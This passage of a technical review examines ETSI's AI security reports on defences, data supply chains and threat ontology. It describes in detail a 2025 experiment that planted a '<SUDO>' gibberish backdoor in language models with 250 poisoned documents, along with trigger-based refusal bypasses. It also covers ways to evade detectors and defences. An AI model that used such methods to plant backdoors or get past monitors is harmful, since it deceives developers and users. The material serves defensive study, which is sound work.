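Randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works with any classifier that labels noisy pictures well. It makes many copies of each new picture, adds different random noise to each copy, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. The noise is much larger than an attacker's small, precise change, so the change has little effect on the result.

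The vote also shows how far the attacker would have to go to change the answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for any change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that 99% of the noisy copies come out as "stop" and 1% as "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the vote is only 80% to 20%, R falls to about 0.42.

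The radius measures the total change to the picture, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. A radius of 1 allows the attacker to change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. A sticker on a road sign that changes 400 pixels by 100 levels each makes a total change of about 7.8, well outside the guarantee in the example.

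Obtaining the guarantee also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the pictures harder to classify. With no attacker, the version they used for a radius of 3 got 44% right, compared with 67% for the version at 0.5. No one can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the team estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee therefore holds with very high probability, not certainty.

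ETSI instead describes a developer training a model on noisy data, then training a final model on the labels that come out most often. This omits the vote over noisy copies at prediction time, which provides the guarantee. A developer who followed this description would get a model trained on noisy data, but no certified radius. The mistake also affects ETSI's framework, which lists smoothing among the defences that modify the model. The vote works with any existing classifier, and training on noise only helps that classifier give good answers.

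ETSI also surveys methods that try to prove robustness directly from the network's internal calculations. Exact methods only work for small networks. Approximate methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to certify a picture that is safe.

### Model stealing: watching the pattern of queries

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a way to detect model stealing from a customer's queries. The service records each customer's queries and measures the distance from each new one to the closest earlier query that the model put in the same class. When a customer sends natural pictures, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A thief often makes new queries by altering old ones in small, regular steps, which pulls the distances away from that distribution. The service applies a standard statistical test and raises an alarm if the distances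 stray too far from the bell curve.

ETSI reports that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms. It works without knowledge of the model or its training data. But ETSI adds that an attacker can evade it by imitating an honest customer's queries. The attacker could, for instance, mix in harmless pictures until the distances between queries look normal. This needs extra queries, so PRADA makes stealing a model slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A limit on the number of queries, which ETSI also lists, would then hinder the attacker more.

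Watermarking helps the owner prove a theft afterwards. The developer trains the model to give a strange, prearranged answer to secret pictures. If a rival's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. ETSI points out that this is a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. The watermark survives if somebody copies the model's file, but it does not stop a thief from building a substitute through queries, and the owner may never discover the substitute if the thief keeps it private.

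### Data extraction: training with noise

Membership inference, as in the earlier example of complaints to a clinic, depends on the traces that a record leaves in the model's behaviour. Differential privacy limits how strong the traces can be. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

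Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In this formula ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the limit on pixels in adversarial training. If ε is small, the clinic would have been almost as likely to get the same model without a particular patient's complaint. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the complaint was in the data, and ε is 1, nothing he does with the model can justify raising that estimate above 73%. If ε is 8, the ceiling is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit. A claim that a model has "differential privacy" therefore means little unless it states ε.

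The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a private version of the usual training algorithm. It allows a tiny additional probability that the bound fails. Training repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a random batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one separately. The gradient shows how to adjust the parameters to fit that record better.
2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
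3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It adjusts the parameters using the noisy total.

ETSI mentions the noise but not the limit on gradient size, and the guarantee needs both. Without the limit, one very unusual complaint could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide. ETSI does warn that DP-SGD significantly reduces accuracy for large models with complex data.

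If it is too late to retrain, the clinic can limit queries or make the model's answers less informative. One such method, MemGuard, is another case of an attack used as a defence. It assumes that the attacker uses his own classifier to predict, from the clinic's confidence scores, whether a record was in the training set. MemGuard adds noise designed to make that classifier predict wrongly, so the scores become adversarial examples.

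### Attackers who adapt

Almost every defence above has a way around it. ETSI writes that most defences against evasion are aimed at specific attacks and are "easily broken once the attacker can adapt". It cites three papers as evidence, including one from 2017 in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Some defences, for example, round the pixel values before they reach the model. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker's algorithm can no longer calculate which way to shift each pixel, and the model looks very robust in tests. But the misleading pictures still exist, and the attacker finds them again by substituting a smooth function for the rounding when calculating the gradient. If the defence uses randomness instead, the attacker averages over many random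 draws. The survey also describes the history of JPEG compression as a defence. Researchers found that compressing a picture removes many adversarial changes, others then made changes that survive compression, and a later team responded by varying the level of compression at random.

ETSI doesn't always apply its general warning to individual defences. It describes two detectors that look for unusual statistics inside the network and reports that both worked in experiments. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten one in a 2017 paper, and Tramèr and colleagues had beaten the other in a 2020 paper. ETSI cites both papers, along with a third, for that warning.

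The report argues for using breakable defences anyway, because adapting an attack to a defence takes effort, which makes adaptive attacks less likely in practice. Google's 2026 search for prompt injections gives this some support, since it found few advanced attacks. The argument works for a system that few people have a reason to attack, but much less well for spam filters and malware scanners, which ETSI itself describes as attractive targets where attacks and defences change quickly. A spammer who loses money whenever the filter improves will make the effort to adapt, and once somebody has published a working attack, the next attacker needs far less effort.

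Defences with a proof avoid part of this problem because the guarantee covers every attack of the kind it describes. ETSI cautions that attackers can choose a different kind. The usual measures of distance between pictures do not match human perception well, so an attacker can make a change that is large by those measures but that a person would barely notice. An attacker may also not mind if people see the change, as with the sticker on the stop sign.

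Researchers in 2025 found the same pattern in defences for language models. Several published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) had stopped nearly all attacks in their designers' own tests, but most failed when other researchers tailored attacks to them. A reported success rate is therefore less reliable unless someone who knows how the defence works has tried to break it. ETSI left this kind of testing to a separate report.

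### Using the survey, and the edition of 2024

The survey was a good starting point for someone securing an image classifier in 2021. A carmaker could look up evasion, see that adversarial training had held up better than most alternatives, and avoid wasting months on defensive distillation, a training method that ETSI reports is less effective against attackers who adapt. But ETSI gives no guidance on combining defences. It notes that how they interfere with each other is still being researched, so a carmaker that wanted protection against all five attacks would have to test for itself how much accuracy its classifier kept.

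The survey is less useful for other kinds of AI. ETSI chose to concentrate on deep learning, and most of its examples are classifiers, often tested on small standard sets of images. STRIP and randomised smoothing both depend on a fixed list of possible answers, which a language model summarising someone's inbox does not have. Query limits and private training can in principle be applied to language models, and later experiments have shown that poisoning threatens them too. But the table includes no defence that would help a company whose assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email, which was a reasonable omission in March 2021.

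The survey's gaps are harder to excuse in TR 104 222, which the committee completed on 10 July 2024. ETSI kept the same five attacks, the same defences in the table and the same 96 references, none later than 2021. It added a sentence saying that the defences can serve as measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control for attacks". This is almost word for word what Article 15 of the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. The EU published the Act two days after the committee finished the report, and the references do not include it.

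ETSI also added a few words on the two attacks that query a model. It now says that model stealing violates the model's confidentiality and that data extraction exploits its vulnerabilities. These phrases again resemble Article 15, which mentions "confidentiality attacks or model flaws". They describe the attacks poorly, because data extraction also attacks confidentiality, as ETSI had explained in 2021.

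## The report on the data supply chain, August 2021

Some defences in the survey work only if developers know where their training data came from. The group took up this subject in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (GR SAI 002), published in August 2021.

ETSI uses the term "data supply chain", without formally defining it, for the whole route that data takes to a model, from the sensor or website where it originates, through storage, cleaning and labelling, to training and testing. The route often loops back, because developers retrain a deployed model on new data from its use. A model can also be part of the chain if it generates training data for another model.

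The group gave data its own report because security usually works by restricting access to a system, whereas machine learning needs constant access to large amounts of data. Collecting and labelling that data is expensive, so developers look for it outside their organisations. According to ETSI's abstract, suitable data is often scarce, which pushes developers towards less suitable sources. Because developers reuse both data and models, one poisoned dataset can cause problems for a long time.

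The report covers tampering but not theft, which the group regards as a traditional security problem. It gives little attention to confidentiality, even though the stated aim is to prepare standards for the "integrity and confidentiality" of shared data.

ETSI found no published case in which tampering with a data supply chain had done substantial harm, though it pointed out that a competent, targeted attack would be hard to detect. In one real example, somebody uploaded many nearly identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) to a website that scans suspicious files. This was apparently done to get the samples classified as malicious, although most of them could not run. In an experiment on medical data, a fairly small number of false records caused a large change in the recommended dose of a blood thinner for more than half of the patients.

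### The route from source to model

Suppose the company with the mail filter replaces its old program with a language model. It scrapes ten million web pages so the model can learn how people write, and it buys 100,000 emails that a vendor has labelled as junk or genuine.

The web pages are open data that people wrote for other purposes. A site's owner can change a page at any time, and anyone who can post on the site can add text. ETSI calls this data injection and considers the acquisition stage particularly vulnerable to it. The attacker needs no access to the company's own systems.

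More organisations have handled the emails. The vendor collected them from its customers, a contractor labelled them, and a cloud provider stores them. ETSI thinks processing offers the greatest opportunity for harm, because the people who clean and label data have to be able to change it. A labeller with access only to the labels can mark a fraudster's messages as genuine, while someone with full access can rewrite the messages themselves. If the contractor works for several vendors, one dishonest employee can affect them all. Cloud storage sends the data over more networks and gives the vendor less control, though ETSI thinks the largest providers usually offer better security than a firm could build for itself.

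ETSI based its account of these arrangements partly on unpublished research by the defence company Northrop Grumman into British organisations. The organisations did most of their data processing in-house, but some had customers or other outsiders do it. Many also used pre-trained models, which have their own supply chains that the organisations using them may know little about.

The company sets aside some of the emails for testing, and ETSI considers securing them as important as securing the rest. If the labeller marked the same fraud as genuine in both the training and test emails, the test counts the filter as correct when it lets that fraud through. The web pages also affect the finished filter. In one of ETSI's examples, an attacker tampers with a language model that prepares text for an email classifier, and malicious messages then get past the phishing filter.

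An attacker may be able to degrade a model without changing its training data. ETSI cites researchers who did this in 2021 by changing only the order in which the model received the data.

### The laws and standards of 2021

The group found no law, policy or standard specifically on the security of AI data supply chains. Most of the laws it reviewed protect privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the purposes for which companies may use personal data and requires them to keep it secure, but lets them and their contractors decide how. The group thought the law might also encourage more transparent models, which are easier to inspect for tampering. The United States had a mix of federal and state rules, of which the group considered California's 2018 privacy act the most significant. Japan had specific guidance on preventing leaks and losses of personal information, while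 Russia had only a general duty to protect it.

These laws would not help the company much. A misleading web page that mentions no real person contains no personal data, so privacy law does not apply to it. ETSI also noticed that attackers might exploit privacy rights. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, and if enough people do, a model trained on that data may no longer be valid. A group that organised such requests could, for instance, get a whole category of genuine mail removed from the vendor's collection.

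The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had formed a joint subcommittee on AI in 2018 and published a report on the trustworthiness of AI in 2020. The US standards institute NIST, the International Telecommunication Union and a Chinese national committee had also studied AI standards. None of this work dealt specifically with data supply chains.

ETSI did not think the gap was necessarily a bad thing, since ordinary security covers many of the threats. It still saw value in guidance for AI data and proposed five principles for it:

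- check hashes;
- retrain on trusted data where possible;
- follow good security practice, including minimal access rights;
- keep logs at every stage;
- apply normal supply-chain guidance to data and models.

The list does not include a record of where the data came from, although the group stressed the importance of such a record in the introduction. ETSI addressed this omission in 2025 by including a principle on documenting data in its baseline.

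### Ordinary security and measures for learning systems

Most of the report's practical advice is general and would apply equally to a payroll database. The company should train its staff to recognise phishing, install updates promptly, protect its passwords and give each labeller access only to the messages he is working on. It should also set minimum security standards in the vendor's contract and have a plan for incidents. These measures reduce the number of people who can alter the data and make it easier to find out who did, but they have no effect on a web page whose owner wrote it to mislead.

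Other measures, specific to machine learning, look for unusual data or limit its effect on the model. ETSI refers to the cleaning methods in its survey and adds that an attacker can defeat the removal of outliers by gradually shifting the boundary between normal and abnormal. Frequent retraining on new data limits the damage from any single poisoned dataset, but it gives attackers more chances to add another. ETSI recommends fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset) with data the company has checked itself.

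The group reports that federated learning can weaken poisoning in some cases, and argues that a larger and more varied pool of data leaves an attacker with less control over the whole. But it also notes that the organiser never sees the participants' data, which makes risks in the supply chain much harder to assess.

### What a signed hash can prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. The vendor hashes its file of labelled emails and signs the hash with a secret key. The company checks the signature with the vendor's public key, hashes the file it received and compares the two hashes. If they match, the file is the one the vendor signed. Without the signature, an attacker who replaced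 the file could replace the hash as well.

For large collections, ETSI suggests a hash tree. The company hashes each web page, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it signs. With ten million pages, this takes 24 rounds of pairing, and the company needs only 24 other hashes to check a single page later.

The hash and signature don't show whether the content was sound when the vendor signed it. If a labeller had already marked 250 fraudulent emails as genuine, both would still be correct, and every buyer would get the same wrong labels. A lawful change also breaks the match, just as tampering does, so if the vendor erases one email at the sender's request, it has to sign the collection again.

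A hash can expose tampering with web data only if it was made before the tampering. Large image collections are often just lists of links, and each user downloads the pictures separately. An attacker can buy an expired web address on the list and put up a different picture after the compiler has checked the original. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, at about $60. A hash made at the time of the check would expose the switch. A hash would not help against a vandal who edits a Wikipedia article just before the site publishes one of its regular copies. Editors may remove the false text from the article within minutes, but it stays in the copy, whose hash is valid.

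Developers who need more assurance can apply hashes and signatures to the whole process. ETSI lists the items to cover, which are the raw data, the exact preparation steps, the model's design, the training settings, the initial and final parameters, the test results and the random seeds. A program derives its random choices from these seeds, which are numbers. The choices usually include the order of the data, so an auditor with the seeds can detect a reordering attack.

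But to verify all this, the auditor essentially has to repeat the training. That is very expensive for a large model, so ETSI accepts checks of selected steps for less critical systems, but warns that a strong attacker will probably evade them. If the company recorded 1,000 steps and the auditor repeats ten at random, someone who tampered with a single step has a 99% chance of escaping detection. Even repeating every step only proves that this data and these settings produced this model.

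### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers studying attacks on language models often assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below, which is more than most attackers could place.

In October 2025 a team from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when its input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document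 had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens.

They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found best for a given amount of computing power, so the larger models' training data contained far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

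To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the writing had clearly deteriorated. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The table gives the results for 250 documents, and the values in its last column are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts.

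| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoning affected the smallest model least, although its training data had the highest share of poisoned documents. If clean text diluted the poison, that model should have been affected most. With 500 poisoned documents, the effect was similar across all four model sizes. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text also made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed for the backdoor to work.

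The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of the bought emails. The researchers trained Meta's freely available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Buying a larger labelled set therefore gives a company little protection if a dishonest labeller has planted the same number of poisoned examples in it. The team notes that developers often hire outside contractors for such data, but that there has been less research on how practical it is to infiltrate those contractors than on how practical it is to poison the web.

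The study does not show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and according to Anthropic, earlier researchers had more difficulty with backdoors that insert faults in computer code or bypass safety rules. The team did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. This partly supports ETSI's advice to retrain on trusted data, though how fast the backdoor faded depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

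The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this the real obstacle and remarks that somebody who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. But the obstacle may be modest. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that backdoored the largest model in the experiment.

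Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can examine the data and the model afterwards. The defender must have kept the data to do this, which is a good reason for the logs and hashes that ETSI recommends. The defender's search must also be able to find very rare items. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

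An automatic filter would find random gibberish much more easily. ETSI had written in 2021 that poisoned data must lie outside the typical range of inputs to be effective. The gibberish fits this description, but the spam about a rival's bid in the survey's research did not, and that attack still worked. Souly and colleagues also mention work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model a secret response to a particular prompt without including either in the training text, so searching the data for them would find nothing.

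### Is a small share of bad data harmless?

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses posts in public discussions to try to make a model prefer one of two named entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters chose the entity the posts favoured 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when the posts made up 0.001% of the training tokens, to 64.8% at 0.01% and to 73.9% at 0.1%. The effect therefore grew with the share of poisoned tokens, but much less than proportionally. The increase over the clean model at 0.001% was still about a sixth of the increase at 0.1%.

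Much of the bias disappeared when the researchers later trained the models to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore recovered better from this kind of poisoning, but even the largest had only a tenth as many parameters as the biggest model in the 2025 study.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies general damage to a model rather than a hidden trigger or a preference. The researchers poisoned the training data with gibberish, or with French replies to English documents, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Sensitivity depended on both the size of the model and how far training had progressed. A percentage of poisoned data that is tolerable for one model may therefore be too high for another, or for the same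 model at a different point in training.

A low percentage is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the developer also knows what kind of attack to expect. If 99.99% of the company's ten million pages are clean, 1,000 are not, which is four times the number of documents in the 2025 experiment. The result also weakens ETSI's argument that more varied data helps federated learning by reducing the attacker's control. Adding participants reduces the attacker's share, but it may not reduce the number of poisoned examples he can contribute. However, the 2025 study did not cover federated learning, where the way the organiser combines the models may change the result.

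### The edition of January 2025

The new edition, TR 104 048, dates from January 2025, according to *Polish presidency AI workshop*, a presentation on the committee's work (Cadzow, 2025). That was nine months before the experiment with 250 documents. ETSI kept the scope almost word for word and added an opening sentence about the security problems that data supply chains cause in AI development. The document still covers tampering but not theft, and ETSI still presents it as an analysis of gaps in existing methods and initiatives.

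The report found in 2021 that no law dealt specifically with the subject. By January 2025 this was out of date, at least for high-risk systems in the EU. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of these systems to consider where their data comes from and, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning, although these duties did not yet apply in January 2025.

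## The threat ontology, January 2022, and its second version of 2025

The group agreed in 2019 to write a threat ontology as one of its first documents, but published it only in January 2022, after the reports on problems, defences and data. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the group took on the work because people had no common understanding of what an attack on AI is. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), or GR SAI 001, aims to define an AI threat and explain how it differs from other threats.

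The group spreads this definition over several clauses. When AI is the target, the difference is that its behaviour depends on its training data, so anyone who changes the data changes the system. When AI is the attacker, the difference is that it can monitor an attack, learn from the result and adjust the next attempt. A human attacker can do the same, and the group concedes at the end that it found no characteristics unique to artificial intelligence. In the group's account, AI mostly gives attackers speed, scale and automation.

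### Taxonomies and ontologies

A taxonomy sorts things into classes and subclasses. An ontology, in information science, also states how things in different classes are related. In ETSI's example, a taxonomy of plants puts the potato among the nightshades with the tomato, but it does not include poutine, a Canadian dish of chips, gravy and cheese curds. If someone adds the statements "poutine contains chips" and "chips are made from potatoes", a program can infer that a person who avoids nightshades should not order poutine.

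The usual statement in a taxonomy is "A is a B", but an ontology can use any verb. ETSI expects most of the ontology's relations to work in both directions without being symmetrical. For example, a pupil is expected to trust a teacher, but the teacher is not expected to trust the pupil.

RDF (Resource Description Framework) and OWL (Web Ontology Language) are two common languages for writing ontologies. Both build on statements with a subject, a predicate that names the relation, and an object, such as "threat agent – enacts – threat".

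ETSI also illustrates the idea with an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ

Y is the field the ontology explains, each X is a concept, each β is the relation between that concept and the field, and µ stands for concepts nobody has identified yet. The comparison is poor because a number can express how much a concept matters, but not that an attacker enacts a threat or that a defence protects an asset. The equation also links each concept only to the field as a whole, while an ontology is useful because it links concepts to each other.

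### The older method of threat analysis

The group built on a method that ETSI first published in 2003, called TVRA, for "threat, vulnerability, risk analysis". ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2025), or TS 102 165-1, is a recent edition. Its main terms are easiest to explain with a company that sells a malware scanner:

- An *asset* is anything of value to the organisation, such as the files on which the company trains its scanner.
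- A *threat* is the potential cause of an incident that may do harm, such as data poisoning.
- A *threat agent* is whoever or whatever can act against an asset, such as a malware author.
- A *vulnerability* is a weakness together with a threat that can exploit it. If the company trains on files from strangers, that is a weakness, and it becomes a vulnerability because somebody can poison those files.
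- An *unwanted incident* is the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- A *countermeasure* protects against the threat.

TVRA also has a taxonomy of threats with four main branches: interception, manipulation, repudiation (falsely denying an action) and denial of service. The group put data poisoning under manipulation, as a form of information corruption.

Some attacks on AI are harder to classify. The group describes attackers as trying to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong things, which roughly correspond to evasion, poisoning and the theft of models or data. An annex to the 2025 edition of TVRA classifies the "do" and "learn" attacks as manipulation but does not assign the "reveal" attacks to any branch. Interception, which ETSI explains as eavesdropping on communications, does not describe a paying customer who copies a model by querying it. Unauthorised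 access might fit, if the customer's contract forbids copying.

The method calculates risk as impact times likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 3. An analyst estimates likelihood from the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. The group argues that using AI to attack raises the likelihood but leaves the impact unchanged. If a successful attack on the scanner has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, the risk is 6. Automating the attempts might raise the likelihood to 3 and the risk to 9.

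This is reasonable for a single attack, but under TVRA, analysts should also consider the cumulative impact of repeated attacks on the same asset. An attacker who uses AI to succeed fifty times instead of once does more harm in total, and a likelihood score capped at 3 cannot reflect that.

### What the group added for AI

The group identified four places for AI in the TVRA model. AI can act in place of a human threat agent, it can be an asset, it can be a countermeasure, and it can be a specific threat against known weaknesses. The relations it then added are few:

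- An AI threat agent is an instance of a threat agent.
- An AI-enabled countermeasure is an instance of a countermeasure.
- Both have observation as a property, so they can see the effect of an attack and adapt.
- Poisoning modifies information.
- Machine learning "is enabled by" statistics.

Observation helps an attacker who has more than one way to attack. A program that sends out fifty versions of a fraudulent email can see which ones get through and write more like them. The group points out that if there is only one way to carry out an attack, and the defender can always block it, intelligence will not help the attacker.

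The list has no statement about AI as an asset, although the group's earlier reports were mainly about attacks on AI. The group discusses these attacks at length in ordinary prose, but its formal additions mostly describe AI used to attack or defend.

### Trust and statistics

The trust model lists five classes of people and organisations around a deployed system. ETSI illustrates them with face recognition, but they also apply to a hospital that installs the malware scanner. The hospital is the *data owner*, the scanner company is the *system or model provider*, and a website that collects suspicious files is the *training data provider*. The hospital's staff are *consumers*. *Outsiders* are everyone who can influence the system's inputs, including visitors, disloyal employees and malware authors.

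One person can belong to several classes. The company's problem is that a malware author who uploads files to the website is both an outsider and, in effect, a provider of training data. But the group does not state which class trusts which. If it added three statements (the hospital trusts the company, the company trusts the website, and the website accepts files from anyone), the list would show how a stranger's file can affect the hospital.

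The group also describes attacks on trust. An attacker could flood a security analyst with false alarms until the analyst stops trusting the malware scanner. The group calls this "reputational compromise" and counts it as a loss of availability. Trusting the scanner too much is also dangerous, for example if staff assume it will catch kinds of malware that were not in its training data.

The group's main point about statistics is that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes deliberate misuse harder to detect. It says that the same inputs will not give a single, testable output; for example, two models trained on the same data may differ. That is true of training, but a finished malware classifier normally gives the same verdict each time it scans the same file. The company does, however, lack a known correct version to compare a newly trained model with.

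One substitute is to compare two independently developed models. The group suggests Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two scanners check 1,000 files and each flags 100, of which 80 are the same. They agree on 96% of the files and would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is 0.78. After an update, the second scanner flags 60 files, 50 of which the first also flags. Agreement falls to 94%, but κ drops to 0.59, which is a good reason to investigate.

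Kappa would not reveal an attack that affects three files in a thousand. If both companies trained their scanners on the same poisoned website, the scanners could give the same wrong answer. The group considers it generally infeasible to detect misuse of a model whose inner workings are hidden.

### A poisoned scanner, line by line

ETSI does not trace any attack through the whole ontology, but its relations are nearly sufficient to trace one on the malware scanner. Suppose the company retrains its model every month on files from the website. A malware author uploads several hundred harmless programs containing the same unusual block of code. The website correctly labels them harmless, and the model learns to treat the block as a sign of a safe file. The author then adds the block to his malware.

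| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning service | is an aggregation of | the training set, the model and other assets |
| Training set | has | a weakness: it includes strangers' files |
| Malware author | enacts | data poisoning |
| Data poisoning | is a | corruption of information |
| Corruption of information | is a | manipulation |
| Data poisoning | modifies | the training set |
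| Vulnerability | is composed of | the strangers' files and data poisoning |
| Model | encodes | the training set |
| Exploiting the vulnerability | may lead to | missed malware |
| Limit on files from one source | protects against | data poisoning |

All of these relations except "encodes" come from ETSI's model or follow its wording closely. The group explains in the text that a model encodes information about its training data, but does not make this a formal relation. Yet this relation makes the example an AI threat. Without it, an analyst can record that somebody corrupted a collection of files, but not why a hospital's scanner then lets malware through.

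A plain list of attacks would reduce the whole table to a single entry, "data poisoning". With the table, the analyst can follow connections. If the company trains a second product, such as a filter for email attachments, on the same files, the analyst can add one line to show that the attack threatens both. A weakness with no countermeasure attached is a gap in the defences. The relations can also link different attacks. ETSI mentions that an attacker may have to pose as an authorised user before he can corrupt data, and may steal a model to prepare an evasion attack.

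However, the analyst has to know about the weakness before writing it down, because the ontology does not find new ones. With ten statements, a whiteboard sketch would work just as well. An ontology is worth the effort when there are hundreds of statements and software to search them.

### The technical specification of March 2025

The committee completed the second version on 4 March 2025, as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), or TS 104 050. The scope is almost the same, but now includes defining the document's terms. Cadzow describes it as a common terminology, aligned with those of CEN and ISO, for both experts and less informed readers.

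The specification itself defines seven terms: artificial intelligence, its narrow, general and super varieties, cognition, predicate and reasoning. None of them is a security term. TVRA defines "threat" and "threat agent", but "AI threat" still has no definition. For other terms, ETSI refers readers to its problem statement and to ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary of AI. ISO and IEC use "artificial intelligence" for a field of research and development, whereas ETSI uses it for an ability of a system, and the specification doesn't say which meaning takes precedence.

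The definitions of narrow and general AI are also outdated. Narrow AI applies intelligence to "only one context", while general AI can handle any intellectual task as well as a human. A language model that translates letters, writes code and summarises email does not fit the first definition, and it may not fit the second because it fails at other tasks. The committee nevertheless kept the group's decision to concentrate on narrow AI.

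TS 104 050 (ETSI, 2025) makes one useful correction to the ontology. It calls an AI threat agent a "specialisation" of a threat agent, where the group had called it an "instance". An instance is one particular thing, as Fido is an instance of a dog, while a specialisation is a narrower class, such as poodles. The new term is correct because AI attackers are a class. The committee also gave this class three abilities, "observe", "react" and "learn", and a data model as an attribute. But it did not update its table of RDF expressions, which covers instances and lacks RDF's standard expression for a subclass.

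The committee also added notes warning that poisoning is hard to identify clearly, and that poisoned data can make a system biased even if the original data was unbiased. It removed the group's chapter on risk assessment, although much of that material also appears in the AI annex of TVRA. Some cross-references are now wrong. One directs readers to clause 5 for risk management material that is no longer there, and another mixes up the survey of defences with the ISO vocabulary.

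The specification's main text has two requirements. AI "shall be considered" in relation to the main elements of TVRA's description of an attack, in both offence and defence. An attacking AI agent "shall be modelled" as a specialisation of a threat agent. In 2022 the group had written "should" in the first and had worded the second as a description rather than a requirement.

ETSI's principles, listed in TVRA, call for "clear and obvious means" of showing that an implementation complies with a requirement. The specification has no test for either requirement. An auditor could check the second by looking at how a company's threat analysis represents an AI attacker. The first is much weaker, because a company can say it considered AI without any evidence that it did. Apart from the covers, little in the two versions shows that only the later one sets requirements.

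### Is there a version for software?

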